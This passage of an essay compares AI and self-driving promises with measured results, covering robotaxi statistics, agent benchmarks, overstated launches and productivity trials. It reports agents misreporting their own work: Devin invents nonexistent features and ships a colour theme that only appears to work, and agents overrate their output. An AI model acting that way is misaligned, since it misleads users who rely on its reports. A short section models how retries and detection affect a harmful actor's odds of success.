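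The remaining failures also become harder to fix. Urmson described how Google's cars came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on the road. The cars slowed down and handled the situation, but no engineer would have put it on a list of things to test. Musk made the same point when he said Hotz's 2,000 lines of code could not cover "the 8 billion corner cases of earth".

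Suppose a company has 100 test cars that each drive 100 miles a day. If a situation arises once in 1,000 miles, the cars will meet it ten times a day, and engineers will soon have plenty of examples. If it arises once in 10 million miles, the cars will meet it about once every three years. A car that can't handle a thousand different situations this rare will fail about once every 10,000 miles, and fixing any one of them will prevent only a thousandth of the failures. Simulation helps, and Google's simulators were already covering 3 million miles a day in 2015, but engineers can simulate a rare situation only if they have seen it or thought of it.

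People are poor at stepping in when these failures happen. In 2013 Google lent self-driving cars to 100 employees, who had to stay alert in case the system failed. One of them turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for a laptop and a cable to charge his phone. Urmson concluded that drivers pay less attention as the technology improves. A human-supervised car that fails once every 1,000 miles may therefore be more dangerous than one that fails every 10 miles.

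Musk's 2019 timetable suggests that he badly underestimated how long this stage would take. He expected Tesla's cars to be "feature-complete" by the end of that year and reliable enough for people to stop watching the road by the second quarter of 2020. He allowed about half a year to turn a car that could perform every driving task into one that almost never made a mistake.

### What had arrived by late 2026

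*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026. In September Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, 50% more than a year before, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which analyses figures the company must give the state's regulator.

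Between July and September, remote staff still assisted Waymo's cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles. That is five times the failure rate of the imaginary commuter's car, which failed every ten weeks. Waymo can run without drivers because a car that is unsure can usually stop and wait for help, so its failures rarely become crashes. Waymo reported 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles, or about one for every 800 times remote staff helped a car.

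This works out to one collision every 166,000 miles, compared with Urmson's figure of one accident every 100,000 miles for human drivers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Urmson gave a round number for the whole country, while the regulator counts any contact, however minor, and Waymo drives only in certain places. But the comparison suggests that Waymo's cars are no longer far worse than people at avoiding accidents, and may well be better.

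Tesla is further behind. It launched its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety drivers, and Musk said the whole fleet would operate without them by the end of that year. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported in August that the Austin fleet seemed to be operating without safety drivers. Its evidence was a public tracking app's log of 170 rides in two weeks, all without a safety driver. Engadget also noted that some earlier rides that looked unsupervised had relied on remote human drivers.

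By the end of September 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision and Waymo's had driven more than 200 million, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). UA.News reports that Tesla's service covers parts of six metropolitan areas, mainly on slower roads. In November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars, slightly more than Waymo, though registered cars don't necessarily carry passengers. Musk had promised a million robotaxis for 2020. Smart Cities Dive reported that he was counting on owners to add their own cars to a Tesla ride-hailing app. The shortfall therefore came more from software that wasn't ready than from Tesla building too few cars.

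Cruise no longer runs robotaxis. California suspended the company's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked down. GM stopped funding the service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

Driverless taxis have arrived, but later than their developers promised and only in certain areas. The car Musk promised in 2015, one that can drive itself anywhere, still doesn't exist. It is already nearly nine years late, and nobody knows how large this downward surprise will become.

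Regulation explains some of the limits on robotaxis, but not most of the delay. California still requires a safety driver in every Tesla robotaxi, and Waymo needed the state's approval in August to expand into Sacramento and San Diego. But in 2015 Musk allowed for slow regulators by giving a separate date for the technology, and he missed that date too. Texas's rules were probably not what held Tesla back in Austin, where it kept its safety drivers while Waymo was already operating. Waymo had more than 250 cars there by June 2026, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026).

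Cost also affects these timelines. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles between July and September without a passenger, and the company pays remote staff to help the cars. A service can therefore be technically possible in a city long before it is profitable there, and the same problem affects the adoption of many other AI products.

Some predictions about self-driving have held up well. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes a 2019 interview in which Urmson expected a few hundred or a few thousand self-driving vehicles within five years, but thought it would take 30 to 50 years for them to be everywhere. Waymo alone had several hundred by 2024 and has around 4,000 now. Urmson seems to have become a much better forecaster after one large error.

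Urmson may also have been too pessimistic about reaching full self-driving through small improvements to driver assistance, which he compared in 2015 to learning to fly by practising jumps. Tesla took roughly that route, and a version of its driver-assistance software now runs its robotaxis. But the robotaxis have driven so few miles, in such limited areas, that it is too early to say he was wrong.

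### Tasks that need only one success

Sceptics can reasonably use this record to argue that developers will overestimate AI in other jobs where mistakes have serious consequences. Autonomous agents that handle payments or medical records, for instance, have to be right almost every time. The argument is weaker for harmful uses that a person can attempt repeatedly.

If a system succeeds at a fraction *p* of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

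1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a success rate of 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A car that completed 99% of its trips safely would have the same chance of at least one accident in 300 trips. A 1% success rate could therefore be enough for a criminal trying to break into a computer network, who might need only what Musk dismissed as demoware. For a taxi company, even 99% is far too low.

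Retrying helps only if each attempt has a realistic chance of success. If a car needs help every 100 miles, its chance of driving from Los Angeles to New York unaided is less than one in a trillion, and no team could repeat the trip often enough to succeed. At one failure in 1,000 miles, about 22 attempts would be enough on average. This may be why even the demonstration came eight years late, although it needed only one success. The delay also supports the sceptics, because it suggests Musk overestimated the cars' basic ability as well as their reliability. Harmful projects with many steps can have the same problem, unless the person attempting them can check each step and repeat only those that fail.

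A failed attempt can also stop an attacker from trying again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, gets the attacker caught with probability *d*, and otherwise leaves them free to try again. Their chance of ever succeeding is *p*/(*p* + *d*). If *p* is 1% and *d* is 0.1%, they succeed 91% of the time, but if *d* is 10%, they succeed only 9% of the time. An attacker looking for flaws in their own copy of a program can fail thousands of times without anyone noticing, but one who must buy laboratory supplies for every attempt, or who gets one chance at a guarded target, needs a far more reliable system. The history of self-driving cars is a better guide to how long it might take to reach that reliability.

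## Launch promises and measured performance of autonomous agents

Like self-driving cars, software agents must complete long series of steps without help, and their makers have promised a lot. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in 2023, ran a language model in a loop so that the model could break a goal into steps and carry them out. It attracted enormous interest, but it often repeated the same steps without making progress.

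In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer. A video showed it completing a paid job from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work. Cognition also said Devin could fix 13.86% of the software problems in the SWE-bench benchmark, about three times as many as earlier systems.

The AI company Answer.AI then gave Devin 20 tasks over a month and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at three, failed at 14, and had inconclusive results on the other three. It copied data from a database into a spreadsheet and built a program for tracking planets, but it completed none of the nine tasks that involved analysing or changing existing code. When a user asked for something the hosting service didn't support, Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that didn't exist. The team could not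 predict which tasks Devin would complete.

With only 20 tasks, Devin's true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 5% to 36%. Some of the failures involved Answer.AI's programming tools, which Devin struggled to use. But Devin did no better in a second test, *Testing Devin*, in which the developer tuliren (2024) reported spending $212 on ten tasks, of which Devin fully completed only the simplest.

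Devin's 15% success rate in Answer.AI's test is close to the 13.86% benchmark result that Cognition had announced. The tasks were different, so this may be a coincidence, but anyone who took the benchmark result seriously would have expected Devin to fail most of the time. The downward surprise came from the phrase "fully autonomous software engineer" and a video of one success. The surprise is therefore weak evidence that Devin's developers misjudged it, since they had published its low success rate.

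An agent that usually fails can still be worth paying for. Four months after the first test, tuliren (2025) considered Devin a good investment at $500 a month, comparing a subscription to giving each engineer three to five interns. Devin still failed when tasks became slightly more complex, and a person had to finish its work.

### The promises for 2025

On 6 January 2025, Sam Altman wrote in his post *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (NDTV, *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*). He also wrote that AI had just moved on to models capable of complex reasoning.

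Other executives hedged less. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AI agents are the new digital workforce," according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, claimed that a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars was imminent. *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, collects Weil's and Benioff's statements and argues that none of what they predicted happened.

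OpenAI was then about to release Operator, an agent that Fortune expected to write code and book travel. ChatGPT agent, a more capable successor, followed in July. Newport describes it spending 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. A tool that can get stuck on a menu for that long is not ready to book hotels unsupervised, even if this particular failure was bad luck.

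OpenAI and the search company Perplexity also launched web browsers with built-in agents, and OpenAI tested a feature called Instant Checkout with the retailer Walmart. According to Observer, the browsers struggled to attract users and the Walmart pilot had underwhelming results. Walmart did better with Sparky, a chatbot in its own app, which about half the app's users have tried. The average order of those users is 35% larger than that of other users, though people planning a large order may be more likely to ask for help.

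Poor uptake is weak evidence about an agent's ability. Shoppers who don't trust an agent with their money, or who prefer to choose things themselves, might ignore it even if it works well. Measuring ability requires giving agents tasks and checking the results.

### Tests on paid projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The work included architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and three human judges compared its work with the professional's. The agent passed if at least two judges thought a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

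When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on six projects, or 2.5% of the total. ChatGPT agent did so on three. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720, or about $287 each, less than half the $633 average across all projects. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents submitted eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

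The judges agreed with each other 94% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost everything fails. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also checked every submission the judges had accepted, which is a better safeguard against inflated scores.

The scores have risen quickly since then. The table shows a selection from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

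| Agent or model | Developer | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 1.25% |
| Manus 1.0 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 3.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 6.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 15.8% |

In July 2026, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder both reported a top score of 16.1%. The figure is now 15.8%, six times what it was less than a year earlier.

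Some of that increase probably came from better testing conditions. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest models had at least $50, up to 24 hours, and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. Fable 5 had $150, partly because it costs more to run. The 2025 tests may therefore have understated what agents could already do, and nobody has measured how much of the increase came from the models themselves.

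The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for the human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it submitted was malformed. An AI judge could easily miss this unless it inspected the 3D file. A company that relied on such a judge could unintentionally overstate its agent's success rate almost threefold.

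Agents have done much better on some other tests. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company where agents browse internal websites, write code and message their colleagues. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a benchmark based on *TheAgentCompany*, language models play the colleagues, and a script checks each task at several points and gives partial credit. The best agent tested in the 2024 paper completed 30% of the tasks by itself, mostly simpler ones. That result is for older models, so it understates what current agents could do on the same tasks.

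Scores also depend on how much of a job the test includes. Mazeika and colleagues cite OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark on which models were already close to human level at specific tasks common to many professions, such as writing and web searches. In the same month, the best agent failed 97.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. A company could truthfully report the GDPval result and still badly disappoint customers who took it to mean that agents could handle whole jobs.

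Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out much of what workers do. It excludes projects that require talking to clients or working in a team, as well as back-end programming (the parts of a program users don't see), which agents may do relatively well. Brand and Burnham (2026) review three such benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They argue that higher scores should go with greater usefulness, but they think the tasks are so self-contained that even very high scores would not show that AI could automate a profession from end to end.

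### How errors compound

Agents struggle with long tasks partly because their errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and all *n* steps must be right, its chance of completing the task is *p*^*n*. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. To complete the same task 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right with a probability of about 99.5%.

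Unlike a car crash, however, many of an agent's mistakes can be undone. Suppose it notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors before moving on. The chance of completing the task becomes

*P* = [*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*]^*n*

With *p* still at 95%, an agent that repairs half its errors completes the 20-step task about 60% of the time, and one that repairs 80% of them completes it about 82% of the time.

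Early agents were bad at checking their own work. Devin produced a colour theme for a website that looked as if it worked but did nothing, so the site still showed its default colours. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures on the Remote Labor Index to agents that couldn't check and fix their own work, especially when that meant looking at a building design or playing a game. The Center for AI Safety found that agents usually overrate what they have made, so it added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. The Center says this improves results but doesn't say by how much.

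The formula also shows how steady progress can feel sudden. If an agent doesn't repair its errors, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% increases the share of 20-step tasks it completes from 12% to 36%, so it still fails most of them. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. Someone who gave up on the agent at 95% and tried it again at 99% would think it had suddenly become much better.

This is a simplified model, because some steps are much harder than others and one misunderstanding can cause several errors. If compounding were the main problem, agents should do worse on projects that take people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rates are flat or rise slightly with the time a professional needed. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length, at least on this index. Current models can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person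 hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

### Coding and other work

Programming suits agents partly because errors are often easy to detect. An agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. Checking an animation or a floor plan requires the agent to operate professional software and judge what it sees. The Center for AI Safety considers such computer skills among agents' weakest.

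Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and has since left, said in October 2025 that there had been "overpredictions going on in the industry". Newport quotes him as preferring "the Decade of the Agent" to the year of the agent. By early 2026, Karpathy was describing a sharp change in coding agents. The two views are compatible, since an agent can become very good at programming long before it can do most other office work. But one programmer's experience, even an expert's, can't establish how large the change was.

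The best independent evidence comes from METR's time horizons. By May 2026, the longest was just over three hours at an 80% success rate. METR's tasks are easier to grade than most programming work, and in its randomised trial of early 2025, AI tools made experienced developers slower. Even so, agents that can reliably finish tasks of this length are far more capable than the version of Devin that Answer.AI tested.

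Company statements make the shift to AI-written code sound more complete than it is. Observer reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's own figure for May was over 80%. Also in January, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be doing most software engineering from end to end within six to twelve months, a range that ends in January 2027.

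Results are weaker for other work. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 still fails about five projects in six. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of the model's work, a ring design, an advertisement and a floor plan, and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the company's newest flagship model leads in using computers and web browsers, but OpenAI is describing its own product.

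### Wrong about ability, date or breadth

Cognition's description of Devin and Huang's "new digital workforce" both overstated how independently existing agents could work. Because the agents already existed, users could discover the error at once. Such claims are false alarms if the speakers believed them, but someone selling an agent, or the chips it runs on, has a reason to exaggerate.

Altman's forecast is harder to fault, because he wrote only that the first agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. It was roughly right for programming. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025, after Altman's post, although Newport treats coding agents as an achievement of earlier years. But 2025 was too early for the wider range of work on the Remote Labor Index, where no model released that year has passed more than 3.75% of the projects.

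Weil was wrong at least about the timing of his examples, since ChatGPT agent could still get stuck on an ordinary web form months after he spoke. Benioff was wrong about both timing and breadth, because he expected an imminent revolution in labour generally, while the clearest progress was in programming. Newport thinks the industry's mistake was understandable, because it seemed natural that an agent good at programming would soon be good at other multi-step jobs.

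Sceptics may have made a similar mistake in the other direction. Around the start of 2026, Newport concluded that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees, and quoted Gary Marcus's view that language models would never deliver them. Within about six months, the best score on the Remote Labor Index had roughly quadrupled. An agent that fails most projects is not a digital employee, so this doesn't refute either of them, but progress was faster than one would expect from either view.

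Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. The Remote Labor Index's sixfold increase became public the same month, but even that increase could be a downward surprise for someone who had expected agents to be doing most office work by then.

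## Model releases and demonstrations that claimed too much

Outsiders checked Cognition's video of Devin and announcements by much larger companies, and found that they claimed too much. Such an overclaim is a false alarm only if the company believes it.

### Google's edited Gemini video

Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a video in which a person seems to chat aloud with Gemini while it watches them draw a duck and hide a ball of paper under a cup. Olson reports in *Google's Gemini looks remarkable, but it's still behind OpenAI* that, when asked about the video, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg it was made by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". The voice in the video was reading out written prompts.

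Google had published examples of the prompts on the day of the launch. In *How it's Made*, Chen (2023) describes showing Gemini a photo of a fist, which Gemini identified as someone knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors when given photos of all three hand shapes together and a hint that this was a game. For the cup game, Chen numbered the cups in the prompt and worked through two swaps before asking about a third. Chen admitted that Gemini sometimes got the game wrong, for example when someone swapped two empty cups.

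Google vice president Sissie Hsiao called the video "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She said the prompts and responses were genuine and that Google had only shortened parts. Her defense doesn't answer the main criticism, that the video appeared to show a live conversation. The video's description mentioned the shorter delays and answers but not the use of still images. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) quotes Vinyals as saying the video showed what products built with Gemini "could look like". It also reports that some Google employees complained internally that the video made impressive results look too easy to get. People at Google knew how the company had made the video, so this was not a false alarm.

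Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on the MMLU exam benchmark was also misleading, because Gemini Ultra's score came from a more elaborate prompting method than GPT-4's. With the simpler method for both, Gemini Ultra scored 2.7% worse than GPT-4, according to The Decoder.

Four months after the launch, Gizmodo's *Google's Gemini Demo* (2024) called what the video showed "still nowhere close to reality". But in May 2024 Google presented a prototype assistant that could talk about what a phone's camera was pointed at. According to Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*, the company filmed these demonstrations in real time, each in a single take. A journalist also described trying the prototype in Tom's Guide's *I just played Pictionary with Google's Project Astra*. Google began releasing the feature on phones in March 2025 and had made it free to all Gemini users on Android and iOS by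 the end of May (9to5Google, 2025).

The video came about five months before a working prototype and almost 18 months before a product that anyone could use. These delays are fairly short compared with those for self-driving cars, although holding a live conversation doesn't show that Gemini can reliably follow the cups.

### Meta's leaderboard version of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks models by public vote. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. If one model's score is *d* points higher than another's, it should win this share of the votes between them:

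*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced that its new Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena's leaderboard, enough for second place. The announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". The version people could download was different, and it came 32nd. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version fell to fifth place once LMArena adjusted for style.

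LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid this and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said users had noticed uneven quality because services were still setting up the models. He denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions.

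Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving Meta when he said this and had had almost nothing to do with its language models since the first Llama, so he was not a neutral or close witness. But his account fits what LMArena found.

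Meta also had many chances to get a high score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of votes against the other model, but can raise a model several places where scores are close together. In practice the variants probably differed, so choosing the best one would also favour whichever was best at pleasing voters. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

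The fall from second to 32nd makes the downloadable Maverick look worse than it was, because the differences between models' scores were often marginal. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which draws on many benchmarks, ranks it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time. An early score for the smaller Scout model was also too low. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, raised Scout from 36 to 43 on its index after it began accepting multiple-choice answers worded as "The best answer is A".

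Meta's claim about how much text Scout could handle was more misleading, because a model can accept a long text without being able to keep track of what happens in it. Meta advertised a limit of 10 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. In a test of story comprehension by the website Fiction.live, Scout scored 15.6% with 120,000 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

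In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said it had changed its policies after the dispute. Google's product eventually became capable of the live conversation shown in its video, but the version of Maverick that Meta released never reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Newer models have since overtaken Maverick, which now ranks 153rd of 240 on Epoch AI's index.

### OpenAI's Erdős claim

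Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists math problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine, he started the list in 2023 for his own use because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved. When he marked a problem "open", he meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney entered one of these problems into ChatGPT, and it pointed him to an existing solution. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Sellke accurately described the ten solved problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, by then OpenAI's vice president for science, omitted that qualification and wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems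 that had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts.

Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing".

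This false alarm was probably an honest mistake, since Weil had little to gain from a claim that Bloom could refute at once. Sellke, who had done the work, had worded the result correctly, and the error seems to have arisen when Weil, an executive, repeated it. A company's leaders can therefore be wrong about a model even when its researchers are right, and the same could happen with a report of a dangerous capability.

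Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, saw the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was becoming less clear. Later models soon did some of what Weil had claimed for GPT-5. By Scientific American's count, AI tools have helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025. The tools still mostly helped by searching the literature, but in many cases the models combined known theorems into new or improved solutions. In at least two cases, according to a passage of the Scientific American article reposted by Human Progress, a model produced an original, valid proof with little human input.

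The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that Tao, the mathematician who started the page that tracks these results, warned that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". Many of the easier ones have had no serious study, which can leave a problem open for 50 years. Several problems that AI "solved" also turned out to have earlier published solutions. The total of 100 is therefore weak evidence about how good AI is at difficult mathematics. Even so, language models soon did more than look up old answers, which is all that some readers might have thought them capable of after Weil's mistake.

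### Expectations before GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Sam Altman told reporters that using it was like talking to a "PhD-level expert in anything", but many users were quickly disappointed. This was partly because the system that automatically switched between faster and more careful models failed on the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. OpenAI also withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, then restored it for paying customers after complaints. Altman later admitted that the company had handled parts of the launch badly.

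These complaints are weak evidence of what GPT-5 could do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes at a 50% success rate, compared with 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than six months earlier. That is a doubling about every three months, in line with METR's trend since 2024. GPT-5 was a downward surprise for people who took Altman's description literally, but not for those who had extended the trend. The description was also too broad, because models released in 2025 could pass few of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

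### Disputes over who or what deserves the credit

Two disputes from September 2026 concern how much a model contributed to a result. The first is over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but the foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models.

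The standard harness is better for comparing models because it keeps differences in the surrounding software from affecting their scores. But customers and attackers can add their own software, so the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with good support. A safety tester who used only the standard harness would have seriously underestimated Astra. Even the lower score was far above the best result when the benchmark came out in March 2026, which was about 0.5%. The foundation did not claim that either score showed that Astra was an artificial general intelligence.

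The second dispute concerns biology. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in the New York Times, reports that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, because "helped discover" covers anything from suggesting the central idea to analysing someone else's data. Even if Anthropic described the enzymes accurately, they could be weak evidence of Claude's ability. Judging its contribution requires knowing what the researchers had already worked out and what they told the model.

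### The modest launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI drew ridicule in 2019 for holding back GPT-2 as potentially dangerous. It promoted ChatGPT very little, releasing it on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and warning that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. Altman said it had a million users within five days. That December he called it "incredibly limited" and said it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important.

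Several of ChatGPT's makers described their surprise in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (Heaven, 2023), in MIT Technology Review. Liam Fedus said the team had not wanted to oversell ChatGPT as a fundamental advance. John Schulman had expected it to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public. Jan Leike pointed out that software developers had had access to much the same underlying models for almost a year.

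ChatGPT's makers were therefore surprised mainly by how many people wanted it, and less by what it could do. But its abilities greatly surprised the researchers whose forecasts Alexander graded. OpenAI's modest description of the chatbot was reasonable about its reliability but a poor guide to how much people would use it.

### Why a list of overclaims gives no error rate

Overclaims like Google's are much easier to find than cases like ChatGPT. Companies attract customers and investors by making their models sound capable, so public claims will tend to be too high even when private expectations are accurate. Journalists also have more reason to report a false claim than a true one, and a company that undersells a model rarely has to retract anything.

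Suppose AI companies make 30 claims in a year that overstate what their models can do and 30 that understate it. If journalists report half of the overclaims and a tenth of the underclaims, a list based on news coverage will contain 15 overclaims and three underclaims, a ratio of five to one, even though the two errors are equally common.

Even a notorious launch can include accurate claims, which a list of overclaims leaves out. Meta said that Maverick was comparable to a new version of DeepSeek's V3 model on reasoning and coding, with less than half as many active parameters (the numbers a model uses to process each token). Artificial Analysis scored Maverick at 50 and V3 at 53 on its general index, and confirmed that Maverick had 17 billion active parameters and V3 had 37 billion. Meta's claim was roughly right and caused no scandal. Estimating how often developers overclaim would require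 checking every testable claim from a fixed set of launches, including the claims nobody disputed.

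## Trials and field data on whether test scores carry over to real work

Meta's comparison of Maverick with DeepSeek's model was roughly right, but even an accurate benchmark score can mislead people about how useful a model will be. Transfer is the degree to which a benchmark score predicts performance on real work. If transfer is poor, people who rely on scores will be surprised downward when they use the model. Randomised trials are a good way to test transfer because they randomly assign who may use AI and when, so the work done with and without it should otherwise be similar.

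### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

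Becker and colleagues measured the change in the time a task took:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative value means AI saved time. Experts in machine learning and economics also forecast the result after reading a detailed description of the trial.

| Source of estimate | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
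| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers forecast that a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 46 minutes with it, but it took about 71. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the slowdown could have been very small, but all the forecasts were far too optimistic. After months of using the tools on their own projects, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time.

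Earlier experiments had given the experts some reason for optimism. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI, but models had probably seen that task many times in training. The projects in METR's trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, but many of the factors were specific to this kind of work. They did not conclude that AI would slow down other programmers, or that better models would slow down the same developers.

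METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

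When developers hold back tasks, a trial can miss much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't affect the other six. AI would save 20% of her total time. If she withholds two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only 12.5%. The original trial had some of this problem too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

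### Patients, laboratory novices and donors

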